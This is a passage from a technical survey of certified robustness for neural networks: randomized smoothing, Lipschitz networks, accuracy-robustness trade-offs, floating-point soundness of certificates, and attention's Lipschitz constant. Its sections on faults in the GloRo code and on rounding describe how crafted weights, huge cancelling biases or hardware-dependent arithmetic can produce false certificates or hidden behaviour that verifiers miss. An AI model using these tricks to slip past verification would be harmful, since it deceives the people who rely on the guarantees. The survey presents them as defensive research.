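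Smoothing requires extra computation at every input to reach this accuracy. The certifier can't compute the vote shares exactly, so it estimates them from a sample. Sun and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy copies per image, which took 14 seconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 39 hours. A Lipschitz network needs only one pass per image.

The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all $N$ copies get the same class, the lower bound on the true share is only $\alpha^{1/N}$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. With $N = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, this bound is 0.9993, and the largest possible radius is about $3.2\,\sigma$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ that is 1.6, so the first row of the table drops to zero at radius 2. Reaching radius 2 with the same noise would take about 218,000 copies, all with the same class. More noise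 raises the limit but makes the images harder to recognise, so accuracy falls from 74.4% to 56.0%.

A smoothed certificate can also be wrong, with probability at most $\alpha$, here one in a thousand. Hu and colleagues consider this risk unacceptable where security is critical, and add that reducing it takes many more samples. But the number of unanimous copies needed for a given radius grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, so lowering $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. The computation needed per image is the more serious obstacle, especially for a system that has to react in real time.

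### Disturbances in the $\ell_\infty$ norm

Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the strongest alternatives to Lipschitz networks are verifiers such as CROWN, which bound the scores over a region around each input. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the verifier that needs the least compute, computes lower and upper limits for every neuron, layer by layer. These limits are loose for an ordinary network, but a network can be trained to keep them tight. Smoothing helps little here because it cannot certify $\ell_\infty$ radii much larger than $1/\sqrt{d}$ for inputs with $d$ numbers.

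*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) explains why Lipschitz networks did badly in the $\ell_\infty$ norm for years. It considers networks that alternate weight matrices of $\ell_\infty$ norm at most 1 with activations that act on each coordinate separately. For some very simple problems with input dimension $d$, no such network can have a certified radius above $1/(2d)$, whatever its size and activation.

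Logical OR is one of these problems. The all-zero input has label 0, and each of the $d$ inputs with a single 1 has label 1. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the layer constraint limits the sum of each neuron's absolute weights to at most 1. Changing coordinate $i$ from 0 to 1 changes a first-layer neuron's output by at most $|w_i|$, so the average change over all $d$ coordinates is at most $1/d$. A neuron in the next layer combines these outputs with absolute weights that also sum to at most 1, so its average change is also at most $1/d$. The same bound holds at every later layer, including the two class scores.

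The difference between the two scores therefore moves by at most $2/d$ on average, so it moves by at most $2/d$ for at least one $i$. For the prediction to switch from 0 to 1, the difference must move by at least the sum of the margins at the all-zero input and the other input, so one of these margins is at most $1/d$. The $\ell_\infty$ certificate divides the margin by 2, so the certified radius at that input is at most $1/(2d)$, or about 0.0006 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

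The function $\max_i x_i - \tfrac12$ solves the same problem with a radius of $\tfrac12$. It is 1-Lipschitz in the $\ell_\infty$ norm because the maximum cannot change by more than the coordinate that changes most. An ordinary ReLU network can also compute this function if its weights are unconstrained. Dividing that network's scores by its product bound makes it satisfy the constraint without changing its predictions or robustness, but leaves it with tiny margins. The theorem therefore limits what the layer-by-layer certificate can prove about such networks, but does not determine how robust they are.

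A network can avoid the limit by computing maxima directly. MaxMin does so only two numbers at a time, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a MaxMin network needs more than $\log_2 d$ layers to approximate the maximum of $d$ inputs. For 784 inputs that means more than ten layers, and earlier experiments had used at most four. A neuron that instead computes the distance $\|x - w\|_\infty + b$ can find the maximum in one layer. With $w = 0$ and $b = 0$, it returns the largest input, provided no input is negative.

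Their own design, SortNet, generalises this neuron. It adds a bias to each input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and sums them with weight $(1 - \rho)\rho^{i-1}$ on the $i$-th largest, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. Because sorting is slow, training instead sets each absolute value to zero at random with probability $\rho$ and takes the maximum of the rest. The $i$-th largest value is the maximum exactly when it survives and the $i-1$ larger ones do not, which happens with probability $(1 - \rho)\rho^{i-1}$, so the average result equals the weighted sum.

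On MNIST, SortNet had a CRA of 93.4% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3, compared with 91.8% for IBP. On CIFAR-10 it certified 56.9% of images at $2/255$ and 40.4% at $8/255$, typically three to six points more than networks trained for verifiers, and it trained several times faster. On ImageNet images reduced to $64 \times 64$ pixels, it certified 9.5%. These comparisons date from 2022, so they show that Lipschitz networks can compete in this norm, but not which approach leads today.

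### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Some of the accuracy that certified networks lose may be impossible to recover. The best-known argument for this is a classification problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed in 2019, in which accuracy and robustness provably conflict. In one numerical version, each example has a label of $+1$ or $-1$, one strong feature, and 10,000 weak features. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is random, with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

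A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.87% of the time. An $\ell_\infty$ disturbance of 0.06 can shift every weak feature against the label, so that the average has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the disturbance.

No classifier can combine the two advantages. To exceed 95% ordinary accuracy, it has to rely on the weak features in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong. After the attack, the other 95% of examples look exactly like those cases with the opposite label. Since 95 is 19 times 5, accuracy under attack can be at most 19 times the ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

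This is a statement about every possible classifier, but for an invented problem. In 2020, Yang and colleagues replied with measurements on real image collections, where they found that images of different classes lie far apart compared with the disturbances used in tests. If every image of class $A$ is at least $2r$ away from every image of class $B$, the function

$$f(x) = \tfrac12\big(\text{distance from } x \text{ to } B \; - \; \text{distance from } x \text{ to } A\big)$$

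is 1-Lipschitz and classifies all these images correctly with a radius of at least $r$. On the images in the collection, then, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists.

It is harder to tell from distances whether accuracy and robustness conflict on new images. In the problem with 10,000 weak features, two examples with opposite labels are typically more than 5 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, almost a hundred times the disturbance of 0.06. Any sample would therefore look well separated, even though the conflict exists. Human vision is better evidence that images do not have this conflict, since people usually cannot see disturbances of the sizes considered, so they still recognise the picture.

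Béthune and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constraint itself does not make a classifier less accurate, because rescaling a classifier's scores changes its Lipschitz constant but not its predictions. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels until it got 99.96% of them right. Such a network can memorise any set of labels, but its margins may be too small to certify a useful radius.

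They also identify the two ends of the trade-off. Among the most accurate classifiers possible, the signed distance to the ideal boundary has the largest certificates. Allowing errors can make the average certificate larger still. Suppose class $A$ has 51% of its examples at the point 1 and 49% at 3, and class $B$ has half at 2 and half at 4. A zigzag function with slopes of $\pm 1$ classifies all four points correctly, each with a radius of 0.5. A straight line with slope $-1$ has a higher average certificate, 0.51, if errors count as negative. But it changes sign only once, so it misclassifies at least 24.5% of the examples.

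Béthune and colleagues prove that, with more alternating points, the classifier with the highest average certificate can have an error arbitrarily close to 50%. Maximising the average radius alone is therefore a poor goal, and training has to balance it against accuracy.

### Loss temperature decides what training finds

The loss divides the network's scores by a temperature $t$ before the softmax, and this temperature largely determines the outcome of training. For a 1-Lipschitz network, dividing the scores by $t$ has the same effect on the loss as giving the network a Lipschitz constant of $L = 1/t$. The usual setting, $t = 1$, is arbitrary, and Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the poor accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks in earlier work to it. With a better temperature, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

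In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained networks of one design on CIFAR-10 with different constants. The last column gives the accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at a radius of 0.5, about three and a half times the radius in the CRA column.

| Constant $L$ | Accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
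| 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |

Accuracy and robustness both rise from $L = 1$ to $L = 4$, so training at $L = 1$ lowers accuracy without improving robustness. The trade-off begins only above $L = 4$. The network with $L = 128$ has almost no certificates at $36/255$, yet a third of the images withstand the attacks at the much larger radius. Most of its drop in CRA probably reflects a lack of proof rather than a lack of robustness, because its margins are small relative to its Lipschitz constant and its scores seldom change as fast as that constant allows.

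Chiron and colleagues propose a way to choose $L$ without trying many values. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. At $L = 1$ the network is very underconfident, with an average gap of 23 points between confidence and accuracy, because its scores cannot rise steeply enough to reach high confidence. At $L = 128$ it is overconfident. After every pass through the training data, their method, LiST, uses held-out images to find the factor by which the scores must be scaled to be calibrated, then scales $L$ by the same factor.

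On CIFAR-10, $L$ settled at about 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10. The resulting network had 86.6% accuracy, 34.5% CRA and a calibration gap of 0.8 points. This $L$ makes the network's confidence trustworthy, but there is no reason to expect it to suit a user who wants certificates. Adding an offset to the loss, which requires a larger margin on every training image, lowered accuracy to 76.9% and raised CRA to 63.1%, while the network stayed calibrated.

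The same experiments help to separate the accuracy lost by making a network robust from the further loss that comes with certifying it. An ordinary network had 93.0% accuracy and almost none under attack. Adversarial training, which offers no certificate, gave 87.0% accuracy and 61.9% under attack at radius 0.5. None of the Lipschitz networks with comparable accuracy exceeded 46.1% under attack. The most robust Lipschitz network reached 53.0% under attack, but its accuracy on undisturbed images was only 76.9%. It was therefore about 16 points less accurate than the ordinary network, whereas the adversarially trained network was more robust and lost only six points. Attacks can miss disturbances that cause errors, so the true robustness of all these networks may be lower.

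This extra loss of accuracy comes from the architectures and training methods in use, since none of the theorems above requires it. The best LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 suggests that the loss can shrink. Its accuracy of 92.7% is almost equal to the ordinary ResNet-18's, although it needed 512 million parameters and generated data.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke gave a theoretical reason in 2021 why robust networks may have to be large. Their law of robustness concerns a network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples, each with $d$ numbers. Up to constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least

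$$\sqrt{\frac{n\,d}{p}} ,$$

if the inputs have a typical length of about 1. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ labels, but the constant is then of the order of $\sqrt{d}$. Keeping it near 1 takes about $n \times d$ parameters.

The law makes three main assumptions. First, the labels contain some randomness, and the network fits them more closely than it could by learning only their predictable part. Second, the parameters are moderate in size, and small changes to them change the network's outputs only slightly. Third, the inputs come from a distribution, such as a high-dimensional Gaussian, under which every smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs.

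The proof relies mainly on the last assumption. A single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ that is nearly constant on most inputs matches $n$ random labels with probability only about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. For one of them to match the labels, $p$ has to be about as large as $nd/L^2$, which is the bound stated by the law.

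For CIFAR-10, $n \times d$ is about 154 million, which is less than the number of parameters in the larger LipNeXt networks. For ImageNet at the usual resolution of $224 \times 224$ pixels, it is about 190 billion, almost a hundred times the number of parameters in the largest LipNeXt. The comparison is rough, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Images therefore vary in far fewer than $d$ independent ways, and the effective $d$ may be much smaller.

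Wang, Prakriya and Jha, in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, take the law as a sign of an intrinsic tension between accuracy and smoothness. That goes further than the law, which concerns how many parameters a smooth fit needs, not accuracy on new images. A network that ignores the random part of the labels can also be smooth without the extra parameters. The law is consistent with the 1-Lipschitz network that memorised random labels, because that network only had to get the sign of each margin right, while the law is about fitting label values of a fixed size.

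In experiments on 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening LipNeXt fourfold, which increased its parameters from about 64 million to a billion, raised CRA at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing its depth from 32 layers to 128 at a fixed width added only 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10, data rather than network size limited certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert (2025), cited by Brau and colleagues, found that certified accuracy there grows with the logarithm of the number of training images, by about 5% for each doubling.

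## Do the guarantees hold when the network runs in computer arithmetic?

The proofs behind these certificates treat weights, scores and Lipschitz constants as exact real numbers. Computers usually run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of almost every operation. Float32, the usual format, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Float64 keeps 53 binary digits and float16 only 11. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a small example of how rounding can change a result. The sum $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 1 in float64 but 0 in float32, because $2^{24} + 1$ needs 25 binary digits. Doing the subtraction first gives 1 in both formats, so the order of operations matters too.

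A certificate is false if the running network changes its prediction within the certified radius. Rounding can cause this in two ways. The certifier may round its own calculation and report a radius that is too large. Even if the certifier calculates exactly, its proof may not hold for the running network, because rounding makes that network's scores slightly different from those of the exact network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found false certificates from two neural network verifiers, neither of which used Lipschitz constants.

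### Rounding in the certifier's calculation

Linear classifiers show this problem most clearly, because their certified radius $|w^\top x + b|/\|w\|_2$ is the exact distance to the boundary, with no margin for rounding error. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) step from the input towards the boundary by the computed radius, then try many neighbouring floating-point numbers until the prediction changes. On random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs, the attack's success rate levelled off at around 50% when they measured the disturbance in ordinary floating point, and was around 5% when they required a proof that the disturbance's true length was within the radius. For linear classifiers trained to tell two MNIST digits apart, the highest rates were 23% and 0.16%.

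Most of these violations have no practical importance. For one MNIST image, the computed radius was wrong in the 13th decimal place. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius would still not prove that the guarantees hold, because the error grows with the number of operations and the size of the values. Jin and colleagues constructed a classifier whose radius was off by about 1,000, although that radius was above $10^{16}$.

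The proposed remedy is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The certifier then reports the lower limit of the radius. With this change, the attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

### Faults in the GloRo certifier

Programming mistakes can undermine the guarantees more than rounding does. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three faults in the published code of GloRo, the method that trains a network together with its product bound.

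The most serious fault is in the power iteration that estimates each layer's norm. After each step, the code should rescale the vector to length 1, but it divides by the length plus $10^{-9}$ to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless for ordinary weights, but if the weights are so small that the length is below $10^{-9}$, the vector shrinks at every step and the estimate is too low. For a layer with the single weight $10^{-5}$, the code returned about $0.94 \times 10^{-5}$.

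An attacker can make the error much larger. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network without any robustness training, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The changes cancel, so the network's predictions and true Lipschitz constant stay essentially the same. However, GloRo's code certified 98.42% of the test images as both correctly classified and robust at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius changed the prediction for 8,682 of the 10,000 images, so at most 13.2% were robust.

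The second fault is in how the code handles ties. When it computes the score of the "cannot certify" class, it should leave out only the winning class, but it leaves out every class whose score equals the winner's. If all the scores are equal, no class remains to compare with the winner, and the code certifies the input at any radius, although the input lies exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes all scores zero, and this worked on networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

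Only the third fault comes from rounding. With weights of about $10^{-38}$, the code computes a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certifies everything, because the square of such a weight is about $10^{-76}$, far below the smallest positive number that float32 can store.

Even if these faults were fixed, GloRo's code would still use power iteration, which approaches the norm from below. It can also miss the largest stretch if its random starting vector is perpendicular to the direction the matrix stretches most. Tobler and colleagues consider the code good enough for training but not for issuing certificates.

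### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks proofs that code meets its specification. The specification is the definition of robustness: if the program certifies a score vector at a radius, no disturbance up to that radius can change the predicted class. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

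The program uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, and calculates with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. The fractions grow longer with every multiplication, so after each squaring the program cuts the entries to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error to the estimate. It computes square roots with Heron's method, whose estimates stay at or above the true root.

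Bounding the constants took 17 minutes for an MNIST network, about 20 minutes for Fashion MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, where the inputs are four times as large. Each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds to check. With these bounds, CRA was 95.40% on MNIST, 79.54% on Fashion MNIST and 35.95% on CIFAR-10, at most 0.22 points below what GloRo's own code reported for the same networks. The CIFAR-10 figure is low because the network has only fully connected layers and classifies 57.7% of the images correctly.

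The specification still describes a network that calculates with real numbers, so the proof covers the certifier's arithmetic but not the network's.

### Why a rounded network has no useful Lipschitz constant

The function $g(x) = (x + 1) - 1$ is the identity in exact arithmetic, so its smallest Lipschitz constant is 1. In float32, the numbers just above 1 are $2^{-23}$ apart. For small positive $x$, the sum $x + 1$ is rounded to one of these numbers, so the graph of $g$ is a staircase with steps about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ high. Float32 numbers are much closer together near zero, so two inputs only $2^{-47}$ apart can fall on different steps. The ratio of output change to input change is then $2^{24}$, or about 17 million.

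Murray concludes that no Lipschitz constant can describe a network in floating point, since rounding can push the outputs for two almost identical inputs a whole rounding step apart. The ratio of output change to input change does have a maximum, because float32 has only finitely many numbers, but a certificate that divided the margin by 17 million would be worthless. Increasing the Lipschitz constant is therefore not a practical way to account for rounding.

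### How often do false certificates occur?

A Lipschitz bound usually overestimates how fast the scores can change, and this slack might cover the rounding errors. Murray tested whether it does on the three networks from the Dafny study, using the certificates of the verified program. The search uses an attack to cross the decision boundary, then repeatedly halves the distance back towards the original image until it finds a certified point and a differently classified point almost next to each other.

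It found false certificates for all three networks, and Murray stopped after collecting 30 for each. In float32 the radii of these certificates ranged from about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. Even the largest is about 70,000 times smaller than the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 0.141.

A further search for false certificates that might matter to a user found none. It started from unmodified test images, used the standard radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10, and considered only disturbed images with the usual 256 brightness levels. Rounding errors can refute a certificate only if the errors at the original and disturbed images together exceed both the margin left over after the check and the amount by which the Lipschitz bound is too large, and in these networks they are much too small for that.

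An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors large enough to break the guarantee. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and gave the output layer biases that subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz bound stays the same because it ignores biases. But in float32, numbers near one million are $1/16$ apart. A neuron's output of 3.14159 becomes 1,000,003.125, and subtracting the million later leaves 3.125. Adding up these large numbers in the output layer causes further errors.

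The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before the change, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, the search found an image within the radius that the float32 network classified differently. With biases of three and four million, the search refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) on Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10. The true counts may be higher, since the search can miss cases.

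### Adding a bound on the rounding error

Murray repairs the certificate by keeping the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounding the rounding error separately. Let $m$ be the exact lead of the winning class over a rival, $\hat m$ the lead in floating point, and $K$ a Lipschitz bound for $m$. The argument goes from the rounded network to the exact one at the disturbed input $x'$, uses the Lipschitz bound to reach the original input $x$, and then returns to the rounded network:

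$$\begin{aligned}
\hat m(x') &\ge m(x') - E_{\text{ball}} \\
&\ge m(x) - K\varepsilon - E_{\text{ball}} \\
&\ge \hat m(x) - E_{\text{centre}} - K\varepsilon - E_{\text{ball}} .
\end{aligned}$$

Here $E_{\text{centre}}$ bounds the rounding error in the lead at $x$, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds it at every input in the ball. If the last line is positive for every rival, the running network's prediction cannot change within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

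Both error bounds come from following the error through the layers. Let $u$ be the largest relative error of one rounding, $2^{-24}$ for float32. A neuron with $n$ inputs adds up $n$ products, and the total error is at most about $n u$ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. If $D_k$ bounds the error after layer $k$ of a ReLU network, and $r_k$ bounds the length of that layer's exact output, then up to much smaller terms

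$$D_k = \|W_k\|_2\, D_{k-1} + (n_k + 1)\,u\,\big\||W_k|\big\|_2\, r_{k-1} + u\,\|b_k\|_2 ,$$

$$r_k = \|W_k\|_2\, r_{k-1} + \|b_k\|_2 ,$$

where $|W_k|$ is the weight matrix with all its entries made positive. The calculation starts from $D_0 = 0$, and from $r_0 = \|x\|_2 + \varepsilon$ for the ball or $r_0 = \|x\|_2$ for its centre. The certifier also checks at each layer that no number can exceed the largest value the format can store.

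Unlike the Lipschitz bound, $r_k$ includes the biases, so a bias of one million makes the error bound enormous. The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the searches and certified nothing on the three altered networks at the standard radii.

The error bound uses the worst case at every layer, so it is usually far too large. One can tighten the bound before putting the network into use by running the same weights in float64, where rounding errors are tiny. Comparing the two runs shows how far the float32 values deviate at $x$. The float64 run also gives the actual lengths of the layer outputs, which are often much smaller than $r_k$. To cover the rest of the ball, the certifier adds the distance each layer's output can move according to its Lipschitz bound.

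The table gives CRA in percent for float32 networks. HIGGS is a particle-physics data set with 28 measurements per example, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters in 62 or 47 classes.

| Data set | Radius | Rounding ignored | Worst-case error bound | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
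| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

The CIFAR-10 network loses over half its CRA under the worst-case bound because its inputs are large relative to the radius. The rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector, while the Lipschitz term $K\varepsilon$ grows with the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 input is 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST, so rounding takes up a much larger share of the margin. Network size does not explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point. The search found no false certificates for the unaltered CIFAR-10 network at this radius, so the loss reflects a pessimistic bound rather than known errors.

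### Speed and the comparison with ERAN

Murray also cut the time needed to compute the Lipschitz constants for CIFAR-10 from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds. The new certifier does the large matrix multiplications of Gram iteration in float64, bounds their rounding errors and adds the bounds to the result. The norms agree with the exact-fraction results to about ten significant digits. Checking one input then takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop, depending on the network and whether the certifier uses float64 measurements.

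ERAN is the only other public verifier Murray knows of that accounts for floating-point rounding and handles networks of this size. Like CROWN, it bounds each neuron between linear functions. It works with $\ell_\infty$ disturbances, so Murray divided each $\ell_2$ radius by the square root of the number of inputs. The resulting $\ell_\infty$ ball lies inside the original $\ell_2$ ball, so ERAN had an easier task.

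ERAN's published float32 mode certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks because it also runs its own analysis in float32. Murray therefore built a more generous version that runs the analysis in float64 and undercounts the network's rounding errors. The table compares CRA in percent, with float64 measurements for Murray's certifier.

| Data set | Murray, rounding ignored | Murray, float32 | ERAN, rounding ignored | ERAN, float32, generous |
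|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor. It loses more certificates to rounding because it widens its bounds at every multiplication to allow for rounding error, and these allowances compound through the analysis, whereas the Lipschitz method subtracts one error term from the margin. In float64, neither tool lost any certificates to rounding. The comparison favours the Lipschitz method in one respect, because all five networks were trained with GloRo, which keeps the product bound small. ERAN might compare better on networks trained for its own kind of analysis.

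Each of the two Lipschitz certifiers leaves a possible source of error. The Dafny program is verified but ignores rounding in the network. Murray checked the theory of the new method with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program, so it could contain mistakes like those in GloRo.

### Randomized smoothing has the same problem

Smoothing relies on noise to make two close images look much the same to the classifier, so their vote shares should not differ much. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that rounding can reveal the original image despite the noise.

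Their simplest classifier checks whether a single pixel value $x$ satisfies $(x - a) + a = x$ in floating point, with $a = 210/255$. If $x$ came from adding noise to $a$, the test succeeds practically every time. If it came from adding noise to 0, the test succeeds only 46% of the time, so the smoothed classifier gives the two pixels different classes. With 100,000 samples, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around $a$, although the pixel value 0 is only 0.82 away. A classifier of this kind for whole images had certificates of radius 3 for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, yet each image had a differently classified neighbour within distance 1.

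The repair rounds the noisy image to a fixed grid of brightness levels before classification and draws these rounded values directly using random integers. In the one-pixel example, the certified radius falls to 0.6, which is correct. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, certification took 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82, and certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between old and new certificates for any ordinary network they tested.

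They expected rounding errors in Lipschitz networks to be very small and easy to track, because a small constant prevents the network from magnifying them. In Murray's altered networks, the errors are not very small. The constant limits how much later layers magnify an error, but the error's initial size depends on how large the numbers being rounded are. The errors are still easy to track, and the repaired certificate works by tracking them.

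### Low precision and untrusted weights

Someone who trains a network honestly and runs it in float32 can ignore rounding at the usual radii. The margin is much smaller in float16, where Murray found false certificates at radii of up to 0.009, only about 16 times smaller than the standard CIFAR-10 radius. The repaired certifier does not solve this, because its error bound becomes too large to be useful. For a neuron with 3,072 inputs, $nu$ is 1.5, so the bound allows an error larger than the sum of the products' absolute values. Neither the repaired certifier nor ERAN certified any images in float16.

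This matters for the largest certified networks, since LipNeXt gets part of its speed from 16-bit arithmetic. Many processors multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in float32, which reduces the error. Murray leaves a certificate for this mixed arithmetic to future work.

Untrusted weights are a problem in any format. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the computer running them. A sum such as $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ inside a network can turn the behaviour on or off, depending on the number format or the order of addition. None of the verifiers they tested detected the hidden behaviour. Murray's error bound covers every order of addition within a chosen format, but not processors that merge several operations into one or otherwise depart from standard arithmetic.

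A network file usually does not specify such details. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out that the common exchange format ONNX omits too much about the implementation, and they verify networks as C programs instead. Murray notes that this approach still works only for small networks. For larger networks with weights from an untrusted source, a certificate needs a rounding bound computed for the arithmetic the deployed network uses.

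## Can transformers and language models be certified this way?

Most language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so the certificates described so far do not apply to it. Brau and colleagues exclude attention when they state that networks built from standard layers are Lipschitz, and Hu and colleagues avoided it in LipNeXt because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Text is a separate problem because a certificate needs a distance between inputs, and there is no obvious distance between two sentences.

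### Why attention has no global constant

A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each as a vector. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. Softmax turns a token's scores into weights, and the token's output is the resulting weighted average of all the values.

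In the smallest example, there are two tokens, each a single number, and all the weight matrices equal 1. If the tokens are $x$ and $s$, the output for the first token is

$$f(x) = \frac{x\,e^{x^2} + s\,e^{xs}}{e^{x^2} + e^{xs}} .$$

At $x = 0$ both scores are 0, so the output is the plain average $s/2$. The slope there is

$$f'(0) = \frac12 + \frac{s^2}{4} ,$$

which is 25.5 for $s = 10$ and about 2,500 for $s = 100$. With $s = 100$, moving $x$ from 0 to 0.03 raises the second token's score to 3, which gives it 95% of the weight, and the output rises from 50 to about 95. A larger $s$ makes the weights shift faster and also gives the output further to travel, so the slope grows with the square of $s$. Since $s$ has no limit, neither does the slope.

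*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves this for vectors of any dimension, any nonzero weight matrices and every $\ell_p$ norm. In general, the slope contains the variance of the tokens under the softmax weights, which is $s^2/4$ in the example. The slope remains unbounded when biases are added to the queries and keys. The example needs only two tokens, although Luo and colleagues attribute the failure to the unlimited length of the sequence.

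### Bounded inputs

If no token's vector is longer than $R$, attention does have a Lipschitz constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for $n$ tokens and one attention head it is at most

$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|_2\,\sqrt{\|A\|_2^2\,R^4(4n+1) + n} ,$$

where $V$ is the value matrix and $A$ combines the query and key matrices. Distances are $\ell_2$ lengths over the whole sequence. If both matrices have norm 1, the bound is 39 for 100 tokens with $R = 1$. It rises to 387 for 10,000 tokens, and to about 3,470 for 100 tokens with $R = 10$. The bound therefore grows with the square root of the sequence length and with the square of the token size. Language models that generate text use masked attention, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The same bound holds for it, with $n + 1$ in place of $4n + 1$.

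A better proof could not remove the growth with $\sqrt n$ at realistic lengths. If most tokens put nearly all their attention weight on the same token, moving that token by 1 moves most of the $n$ outputs by about 1 each, for a combined distance of order $\sqrt n$. Castin and colleagues give a matching lower bound for sequences up to a certain length, and measurements on BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, show that this length is far beyond that of any real text. Castin and colleagues also state a bound that does not depend on $n$, but it grows exponentially with $R^2$ and would exceed $10^{86}$ for these models.

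The growth with $R^2$ comes from rare inputs. Scaling up almost any fixed sequence makes each token's softmax weights concentrate on a single token, and the slope ends up at most about $\|V\|_2\sqrt n$, regardless of the scale. The exceptions are sequences in which two tokens tie for the highest score, as at $x = 0$ in the two-token example. A certificate that covers every input in a region has to allow for these ties unless the region is proven to contain none.

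On ordinary text, the slopes are lower than the worst case. Castin and colleagues fed passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles through BERT and an untrained GPT-2, and computed the Jacobian norm of individual attention layers. The norm grew roughly with $n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, compared with $\sqrt n$ on inputs built to be difficult. In the trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt n$ on real text, apparently because longer passages also had larger token vectors. These slopes were measured at single inputs, so they don't certify a bound for other inputs.

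### Layer normalization is steep too

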